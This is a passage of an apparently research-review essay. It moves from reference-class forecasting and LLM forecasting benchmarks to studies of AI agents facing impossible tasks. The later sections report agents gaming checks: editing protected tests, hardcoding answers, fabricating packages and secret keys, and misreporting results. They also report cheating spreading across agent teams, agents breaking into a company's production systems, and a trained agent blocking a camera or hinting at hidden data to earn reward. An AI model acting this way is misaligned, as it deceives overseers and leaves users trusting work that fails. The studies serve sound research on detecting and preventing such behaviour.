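2. Find the distribution of their outcomes, such as how far each went over budget.
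3. Use that distribution to forecast the new project.

Flyvbjerg reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Optimism explains only part of these overruns, because cities competing for government money also have a reason to understate their costs. Reference-class forecasting can correct for both, but a promoter who wants a low estimate has little reason to use it.

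### Adding past overruns to a budget

In 2004, the promoter of a second tram line in Edinburgh estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup then compared this budget with the record of past rail projects, using percentages that Flyvbjerg had helped work out for the British government. Half of the past projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, a fifth by more than 57% and a tenth by more than 68%.

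| Acceptable risk of going over budget | Addition to the base cost | Budget for the tram line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £255m × 1.40 = £357m |
| 20% | 57% | £255m × 1.57 = £400m |
| 10% | 68% | £255m × 1.68 = £428m |

The promoter's total allowed for an overrun of only 25%, so on this record the line had a less than even chance of staying within budget. Ove Arup thought the £357 million and £400 million figures were probably also too low, because the percentages describe projects ready for approval and this one was at an earlier stage. Edinburgh's tram project later went over budget and delivered much less than its planners had promised, but one project is not enough to tell whether the percentages were right.

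The forecast also depends on the choice of class. The British guidance counts a guided bus on tracks as rail and a guided bus on wheels as road. A scheme with a base cost of £255 million would need a budget of £400 million if classed as rail, or £337 million if classed as road, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016), planners have used reference-class forecasting in countries including the UK, the Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland. Someone who wants to know whether the budget for a tram line is feasible can learn a lot from this method without knowing how to build one.

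### Predicting which projects people will fund

A fair test of a model's forecasts needs outcomes that nobody knows yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasts for 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help bring new products to market. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. All the forecasters made their predictions over the same three days in late 2025, and the researchers posted the predictions to a public archive before the results were known.

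GPT-5 wrote a 500-word summary of each project, covering the product, team, main features and risks. The summaries left out the product's name, any mention of Kickstarter and the amount raised so far. Each of 19 models then read two summaries at a time, wrote an analysis and chose the project it expected to raise more money. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A project's number of wins determined its predicted rank.

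Two groups of people worked from the same summaries. The 346 managers in the first group made three comparisons each, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. The second group was three current or recent business school students with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. Each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without digital tools.

The table compares the forecasts with the final amount each project raised. The last column shows the total raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest, divided by the total raised by the five that raised the most.

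| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Most of the GPT-5 models had correlations between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's high score was not an isolated result. With only 30 projects, though, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063). The gap between Gemini and the managers is much more convincing (*p* = 0.001). In a second test with 26 other projects and no human forecasters, the correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

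The managers ranked the projects poorly overall but did well at finding the biggest successes. The amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926, so if a forecaster spots the few large winners, it matters little if most of the others are in the wrong order. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's, the correlation fell to 0.67.

This is good evidence that models can predict which products backers will fund. But the money a project raises measures its appeal to backers, not whether the team delivered the product, so the result isn't evidence that models can predict which products will work. A device that nobody can build might still raise a lot if its page is attractive. The same 30 projects could also test predictions of feasibility if someone recorded which teams delivered what they had promised, and when.

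### When almost every venture fails

Investors in new companies often look for a very small number of large successes. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 9,000 anonymized profiles of company founders, of whom 810 (9%) had succeeded. Success meant that the company had raised more than $500 million, or had been sold or listed on a stock market at a value above that.

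A judge that rejected every founder would be right 91% of the time without finding a single success. The researchers therefore measured precision (here, the share of the chosen founders who succeeded) and recall. Unlike the F1 score, their combined score gives more weight to precision, since a bad investment usually costs more than a missed one:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

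The table shows three of the nine models and two trivial strategies. The counts and accuracies are calculated from the published results for six equal parts of the dataset. The precision figures are averages over those parts, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the counts.

| | Founders chosen | Successes among them | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 35 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 91.1% |
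| GPT-4o | 449 | 131 | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 4,440 | 560 | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | about 54% |
| Choose nobody | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Choose everyone | 9,000 | 810 | 9.0% | 100% | 11.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 had high precision on VCBench but missed 775 of the 810 successful founders. GPT-4o had the highest F₀.₅ of the nine models, but predicting that no founder would succeed would have been more accurate. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5's precision as 59.0%, while the original VCBench paper gives 53.7%.

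Precision also depends on the base rate, and in reality only about 1.9% of comparable start-ups do this well. If the models' error rates stayed the same, GPT-5's precision would fall to about 19% and GPT-4o's to about 7.5%, compared with 5.6% for leading venture capital firms. However, Chen and colleagues point out that investors choose from a different pool of companies, and that competition and limited time restrict which ones they can back.

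A model could also score well by recognizing the founders. When the profiles omitted only the founder's name, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77% of a sample of successful founders. With the final, more anonymous profiles, it identified 15%. GPT-4o's precision was 46% on the less anonymous profiles and 29% on the final ones, and the researchers suspect that recognition explains much of the difference.

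VCBench reveals little about whether models can judge a plan, because its founder profiles don't include one. They list education, earlier jobs, any companies the founder sold, and industry. The benchmark would also count as a failure a founder who built exactly the promised product and ran a small, profitable company.

Success is even rarer in *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026), which examined 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Within 18 months, only 528 of the launches (0.78%) had led to a Series A round, typically a start-up's first large investment from venture capital firms.

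The researchers gave three Gemini models 11 facts about each launch, such as the number of votes and the size of the team, but not the product's name or description. The prompt also stated the base rate of 0.78%. The models' average forecasts were close to that rate, between 0.5% and 1.3%, perhaps because the prompt had supplied it.

The models were worse at telling successful launches from unsuccessful ones. Ihlamur and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is higher when the successes are near the top of a ranked list. The best Gemini model scored 0.034, compared with 0.008 for a random order and 0.044 for a simple statistical method trained on 47,071 other launches. The comparison set had only 53 successes, so chance could explain the difference between Gemini and the statistical method.

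In *YC Bench*, Benhenda (2026) proposes a faster test using start-ups from the accelerator Y Combinator, but has not yet tried it on a language model. The paper's simple baseline ranks 196 start-ups by how often their web addresses appeared in Google results before the application deadline. Its top 20 included 14 of the true top 20, but the score that defines the true top 20 is partly based on later Google mentions. The more informative result is that the baseline found only 6 of the 11 start-ups with strong published figures for sales or use.

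### Can models estimate what a project will cost?

Forecasting cost and schedule is closer to judging feasibility than forecasting funding is, but there is much less evidence about how well models do it. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked several models, now out of date, to write parts of a planning document for an unmanned military ground vehicle, then compared the results with an expert's version.

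The expert set a cost limit of $0.60 million per vehicle, and a Claude model set one of $383 million, more than 600 times as much. For the total cost of owning the fleet, the expert's limit was $3.5 billion and Claude's was $25 million, 1/140 as much. By Claude's figures, owning the whole fleet would cost less than a tenth of the price of one vehicle, an error that a reader could spot without knowing anything about military vehicles.

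Claude's text used the right technical terms, and the researchers chose this set of answers for close study because an automated comparison rated it the most similar to the expert's writing. The professional language therefore did not indicate whether the numbers made sense. But the study covered only one vehicle, and the expert's figures were targets in a planning document, not actual costs.

There seems to be no published test of whether language models can forecast how far a construction project will go over budget. *CEQuest* (2025) is a benchmark for construction estimation, but matching a professional estimate is different from predicting the final cost. In Flyvbjerg's rail data, actual costs exceeded estimates by 45% on average, so a model that perfectly imitated those estimators would be just as far off.

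Software projects are even less predictable. The British guidance recommends adding between 10% and 200% to the estimated cost of an IT system, and has no probability distribution to narrow that range. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how many minutes a human expert would need for single tasks. A project combines many tasks that depend on one another, so accurate estimates for each task would not guarantee an accurate forecast of the delivery date. Garikaparthi found that GPT-5 overestimated its own running time, but this does not show how well it would forecast the time a team of people needs.

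Clinical trials would make a better test of feasibility than start-up funding, because each trial has a stated goal and a planned end date. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposed a comparison with completed trials, which would be a start if the models had not already read the results. Forecasting trials still in progress would avoid that problem, as the Kickstarter forecasts did, but researchers might have to wait years for the outcomes.

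### Do models look for similar projects without being told?

Most of these tests cannot show whether a model would take the outside view on its own. The PHBench prompt gave the base rate, and the BRIDGE prompts included examples to show the range of difficulty. Kahneman's curriculum expert knew how similar teams had done but did not use that knowledge until someone asked. To test a model for the same weakness, researchers could give it a project plan without statistics and see whether it started its forecast from similar projects. They could then ask about those projects and see whether the forecast changed.

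The indirect evidence is not encouraging, though it comes from old models. *CogBias* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as much as people do.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found that conversation can make models' planning more optimistic. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, pairs of decision problems, one worded neutrally and the other worded to trigger a bias. They measured how much the wording changed each model's numerical answer, first with no earlier conversation and then after a message from a user who showed one of nine biases.

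The planning fallacy was the only one of the nine biases that messages from biased users consistently strengthened in all eight models. It grew whichever bias the user had shown, and neutral messages often strengthened it too, so much of the effect may come from having a conversation at all rather than from copying an optimistic user. The researchers did not compare the answers with how long real projects took, so the results do not show how far off the models' estimates would be.

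Models may be more useful for suggesting reference classes than for guessing outcomes. Mahesh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write rules for picking out promising founders, such as "has already sold a company or listed one on the stock market". A program then used VCBench data to calculate how often founders who fitted each rule had succeeded. Founders who had already sold or listed a company succeeded roughly 27% of the time, about three times as often as founders in general.

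A simple statistical model that combined the first set of rules reached an F₀.₅ of 27.7%, slightly above GPT-4o's 25.7% on the same data. However, the researchers tested the rules on the same founders they had used to select them, which probably inflated the score. Still, the method lets anyone check the success rate behind a forecast.

### Putting more money into a failing project

Kahneman's team heard a realistic forecast and continued anyway. Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) looked for this behaviour in o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, across 6,500 trials.

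The first experiment copied a classic study of how people make business investments. The model invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. People in the original study were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. The model did the opposite, giving a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had made the first choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. A successful division received about $14 million in both cases.

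In the second experiment, the model advised an executive and never supported a proposal to put more money into a failing division. But it also supported reinvesting in a successful division only 5.6% of the time. This weakens the evidence of good judgment, because the model may simply have been reluctant to approve more money for the same division.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed what to do about a failing division. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals. These figures may contain an error. The paper also gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the average shares of the money that went to the consumer products division. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average share should be about 0.73, but the paper gives it as 0.487.

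In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over 20 years. The division was now failing, and the executive's stock options, reputation and job depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

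This shows that a prompt can lead a model to fund a failing project, but it does not necessarily show that the model misjudged the project's prospects. An executive with stock options in the failing division has selfish reasons to support it, and the model may have been playing that part accurately. The researchers did not run the same task without the personal details, so it is unclear how much those details changed the decision.

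## What do agents do when the goal they are given cannot be reached?

Putting more money into a failing division is only one way to respond to a goal that cannot be reached. Suppose a company asks an agent to move all its customer records to a new system by Friday and then switch off the old one. The new system cannot store signed contracts, so no plan can achieve the whole goal.

| Response | What the agent does | Likely result |
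|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Explains that the contracts won't fit and changes nothing | The move is late, but the company loses no records |
| Ask | Asks whether the contracts could go somewhere else | The company may find another way |
| Keep trying | Retries the upload all night | The company pays for useless computing time |
| Do part of the job | Moves everything except the contracts | Helpful if the agent reports the gap and leaves the old system on |
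| Invent a result | Creates blank files with the contracts' names | The company believes the contracts are safe |
| Break a rule | Disables the check that compares the two systems | The company believes the same thing and has lost a safeguard |

The last two responses are the most dangerous because they hide the failure. After either one, the company may switch off the old system and lose the contracts.

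Partial work can also do harm, because later steps in a plan often repair disruption caused by earlier ones. If an agent moving records to a new system deletes each one from the old system as it goes and then gives up halfway, staff will have two incomplete systems instead of one complete one.

Some software limits this damage by undoing failed steps. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes Repo2Run, which prepares a computer to run a code project. It takes a snapshot before a command that might change the set-up and restores the snapshot if the command fails. This works inside an isolated test environment, but it can't reverse actions such as sending an email or, in the simulated cook's case, contaminating a salad. An agent therefore needs to judge feasibility before its first irreversible step.

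### Tests that no correct program can pass

Impossible tasks are useful to researchers because any claim of success must be wrong. Erziev (2025) wrote 40 impossible requests for *BSBench*, such as one for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8. If a model claims to have fulfilled one, researchers can't tell from the claim alone whether it made a mistake or cheated.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easier to identify. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for existing programming tasks. These tests run a program on chosen inputs and check its answers. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers. A "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, so that a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so that the function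 has to classify 7 as both prime and not prime.

No program that follows the task description can pass the tests. An agent can pass the one-off version by adding a line that returns "not prime" only for 7, or pass either version by editing the tests. The main prompts told agents to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged and stop if they found a flawed test, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

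On tasks based on real bugs in large software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions. On short, self-contained problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI models used more varied methods, including creating an object that compared as equal to any text. Across models, cheating was more common when the original task was easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

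On conflicting versions of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt but only 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the stricter prompt, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time.

### Newer models and what they report

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied the same idea to 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the description. They told agents to follow the description and not to modify the test file, but they also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model had 120 attempts.

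| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 (18%) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 (36%) |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 (84%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | none to report |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | none to report |

Qwen and Kimi cheated equally often, but Kimi's users would usually have found out. Other reports were harder to interpret. In one task, a faulty test required 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol made its program return 210 and said this preserved the tests' "explicit 100°C calibration expectation".

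Asking the models about shortcuts would not have predicted this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had each faced 200 written dilemmas that offered a shortcut, and neither chose the shortcut in any of them.

The researchers also tested whether pressure increased cheating. In some prompts they told the agent that it had failed repeatedly and been criticized, and in others they threatened to shut it down. Cheating rose somewhat under pressure, but the effect was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. When they later analyzed only the three models that had cheated in the original experiment, they found that being told of repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat had no effect. They chose that comparison after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

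Claude Sonnet's perfect record did not hold on other tasks. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Sonnet cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%) from ImpossibleBench, compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 60 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. None of the three passed a conflicting task. The two studies used different problems and prompts, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of work, likewise reports that the framing of a task, the agent's permissions and the grader's behaviour affect the results.

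Ghosh also found that asking for a final report in the prompt was an easy way to uncover the cheating. The models mentioned the special case in their reports in all 55 cheating runs, although Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it during the task in any of their 52.

### Inventing a missing package

Software often depends on packages written by other people. Matter built small code projects that each needed a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The agent could pass the tests only by writing a fake package or changing the tests.

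Agents in Repo2Run and a similar system, SetupX, usually wrote the fake package, and both systems mostly recorded the result as a success. In a larger project, an agent needed a secret key to verify signed messages. It searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match. This is a latent failure because every test passes but the finished software relies on a made-up key.

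Matter then added a rule that banned homemade replacements and made reporting that the environment could not be configured the correct response. SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the package in all 16 runs without the rule, in 15 of 24 runs with the rule in its prompt, and in 21 of 24 with the rule in the project's documentation, which many agents never opened.

### Do agents cheat because they miss the problem?

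An agent might cheat without realizing that the task is impossible. It could mistake the faulty test's failure for an ordinary bug in its own code and adjust the code until the test passed. If so, better judgment of feasibility would prevent most cheating.

The agents' written reasoning suggests otherwise. Ozer and Nti had two AI judges read all 467 cheating attempts, and in 454 of them (97%) both judges found that the agent had recognized the conflict between the test and the description in its reasoning. In about a third, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in about a third it considered whether anyone would notice.

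Matter's logs contain even clearer cases. One agent quoted the ban on replacement packages, wrote "This is explicit", and concluded that it should report a failure. But in the same reply it described a replacement as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires" and wrote one. Another mentioned the ban twice and then called its fake package "the expected environment setup". These agents had clearly processed both the rule and the obstacle, although written reasoning may leave out the real cause of a decision.

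Ozer and Nti also added a sentence telling the agent that the description took priority and to leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. Cheating stopped in all seven models, and in 279 of 280 attempts the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The models could therefore recognize and report the problem, though the new sentence told them what to look for.

Some of the original cheating may have come from a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. A programmer told that a task will be accepted when all tests pass might conclude that the tests matter more than the description. This doesn't excuse agents that edited a file they had been told to leave alone, or that said their code followed the description when it did not.

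Agents may cheat less when they are told outright that a task is impossible. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told this to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 46 runs without further social pressure, none of them edited the protected tests. Under the strictest instructions, Fable reported the problem to a person every time, while Sol usually stopped without reporting it. When a forged message claimed that a person had authorized the edit, Sol edited the tests in 2 of 7 runs with unrestricted tools. However, Zhang counted only edits to the tests, so the experiment may have missed other kinds of cheating. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Sol cheated by changing its own code and never edited a test.

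Agents also cheat when the task is possible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and its AI judges classified 57.1% of final submissions as cheating. The rate was only 16.3% on a task where the data contained nothing to predict, although the judges were told not to count reading the hidden answers as cheating unless the final submission used them.

Training can also make agents more likely to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the small open model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on short ImpossibleBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a set of principles, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat.

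### A signal that rises before a cheat

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a warning in models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. They had models write stories, none involving cheating, in which everyday tasks such as tuning a piano went well or badly. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a "going badly" direction, *v*.

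If *h* is the model's activations at some moment and *v* has length 1, the strength of the signal is

(*h* · *v*) / |*h*|.

The researchers measured this signal in Qwen3.6-27B while the model worked on impossible tasks. The signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before a cheat, then fell to 0.8% afterward. It barely changed in runs without cheating. The size of the rise separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77. A fixed alarm level would work poorly because 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

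To test whether the signal affects cheating, the researchers changed the activations while the model worked:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*|*h*|*v*.

A negative *α* weakens the signal. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of unaltered runs. The last column covers the runs in which it did not cheat.

| *α* | Runs with cheating | Replies to a rejected submission that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
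| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it usually kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts. This is strong evidence, at least for this model and task, that recognizing impossibility and deciding to cheat are separate. At −0.5, the model stopped cheating because it no longer recognized its failures, and in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. Someone who measured only cheating would have chosen this setting.

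The pattern was weaker in other models. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on the impossible tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, though weakening it still reduced cheating. In Qwen, the changes to the signal that affected cheating were about ten times larger than its natural rise, so the signal probably explains only part of ordinary cheating.

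Repeated failures don't explain Claude Sonnet's cheating in Ghosh's tests either. Sonnet produced most of the 55 cheating runs, and 16 of the 55 included the special case in the first version of the program, before any test had run. The number of failures in a row predicted cheating no better than chance.

### Learning from a teammate's cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's response to an impossible task can influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this influence with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench. Every prompt banned cheating and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not complete the task as specified.

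When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The main cause was a statement that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone who were given this statement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

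Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The accepted cheat could have acted as permission, or it could have shown the agents what kind of code would pass. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label was changed to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which showed that permission mattered.

But most agents still copied the cheat, so the label does not fully explain the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A team that leaves rejected work where other agents can read it may therefore spread the cheating method.

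Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted.

Models differed greatly in how they responded to seeing a cheat accepted. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating did not always spread among Luna agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

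### Giving agents a way to stop

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, reports that the agents had met tasks that were impossible as configured and looked for workarounds instead of reporting them. The 198 tasks that no model had solved before made up 22% of the evaluation's tasks but 93% of what the agents discussed on a communication channel they had improvised. Some of the 198 may have been solvable, but OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the incident.

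Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers to test whether being able to report the fault would reduce cheating. Some agents had a tool for reporting it to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. The table shows how often they cheated.

| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

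With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and only the two Gemini models still cheated. The agents solved about as many problems as before, so they were not using the tool to avoid work. However, these problems had honest solutions that the checkers wrongly rejected, so an agent could report the fault and still solve the problem.

Matter gave the same tool to agents that needed a package they could not obtain, and the tool alone had no effect. Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each fabricated the package in all 16 runs and never used the tool. Adding Gomez's policy reduced Luna's fabrications to 5 but left Qwen's at 16. The policy did not specifically mention replacement packages. When Matter added a rule that did, fabrications fell to 0 for Luna and 2 for Qwen.

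When a strict prompt banned fabricating the package but Qwen had no tool for reporting failure, it fabricated the package in only 3 of 16 runs. In the other 13, it kept working until it reached the limit of 60 steps. When Matter added the tool and ended each run as soon as the agent used it, Qwen reported failure in 15 runs and reached the limit in one.

The effect of even this combination depended on the surrounding software. In Repo2Run, with the tool built in the same way, agents still made the tests pass in 13 of 16 runs. The number fell to zero only after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which repeatedly reminded the agent to pass the tests.

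### When a harmful plan would not work

Judging feasibility also matters when the goal is harmful. People who assess the risks of AI models often have to decide how dangerous a model's written instructions are. If they judge only how knowledgeable the text sounds, they may overestimate the danger of a detailed plan that contains an error that makes it useless, or underestimate the danger of a crude plan that a skilled person could repair.

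A more useful measure is how much the model changes a person's chance of success:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it.

Measuring whether AI models help people do practical work requires people to attempt that work, with safe stand-ins for anything dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks, so the models' good written answers did not give them a clear practical advantage.

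This result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might succeed with instructions a novice could not carry out, and about the much stronger models available now.

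## How can a reviewer tell whether an AI's proposal would work?

An overseer is a person or model that reviews an AI system's proposals and decides whether they go ahead. Overseers usually have to decide before anyone knows the results. An agent can write a plan in a minute that an engineer would need an afternoon to check, and some plans will cover subjects the overseer knows little about. The quality of the writing is little help in judging a plan, since the cost limits for a military vehicle were fluently written but absurd.

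Letting people help with the planning does not solve this. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, and varied how much each person took part in planning and in carrying out the steps. Taking part helped people repair bad plans, but it sometimes made good plans worse and took a lot of mental effort. It also did not make people's trust match the quality of the results, perhaps because wrong plans looked plausible. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that people trust a plan more after a model has refined it, but do not get better at judging whether it is correct.

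### Training on predictions instead of results

An overseer's predictions can also affect what an agent learns to propose. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an agent's early steps if they lead to high rewards later, which can teach the agent to cheat over several steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, to write tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. The model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so even a poor program could pass.

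Their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Later outcomes do not change the reward. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

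MONA builds an overseer's mistakes about feasibility into the training. Suppose a robot loads boxes into a van, and the overseer wrongly believes that a tall stack will survive the drive. In ordinary training, the robot would lose reward whenever a stack fell, and would learn to stack the boxes differently. With MONA, it would keep earning approval for tall stacks until the overseer realized the mistake. The robot would also never learn a good way of stacking that the overseer wrongly thought unstable.

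The predictions do not have to be perfect. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world where an agent had to push a block into a hole in view of a camera. With accurate predictions, the agent did the task even though its training looked only one step ahead. With noisier predictions, the training had to look further ahead, and when the training looked too far ahead, the agent learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice.

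Real results can correct an overseer's errors about feasibility, but they can also reward cheating, which was the original problem. In another experiment, the agent had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, which would have helped predict the correct decision. The researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with the result that a fixed model achieved when it finished the task. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on those hints. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose cheating people might not be able to detect, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

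### Agents that review their own work

Overseers could ask an agent how likely its work is to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code. One agent attempted each task, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

The estimating agent gave its first estimate before the work began, when it could read the existing code but not run or change it. It estimated again after a quarter, half and three quarters of the work. Once the work was finished, it reviewed the patch (the proposed code change). In a separate version of this review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

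| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

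All three models were badly overconfident, and all three were worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished patch than before the work began. The evidence for this decline is weak, because with only 100 tasks it could easily be due to chance, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Claude's 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards, while GPT's was 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards.

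A plausible patch may distract a reviewer from what makes the task difficult. In one task, a coding agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before it started, the estimating agent gave it a 45% chance of success, because it would have to know the exact name of a setting in other software. After seeing a tidy patch, the estimating agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

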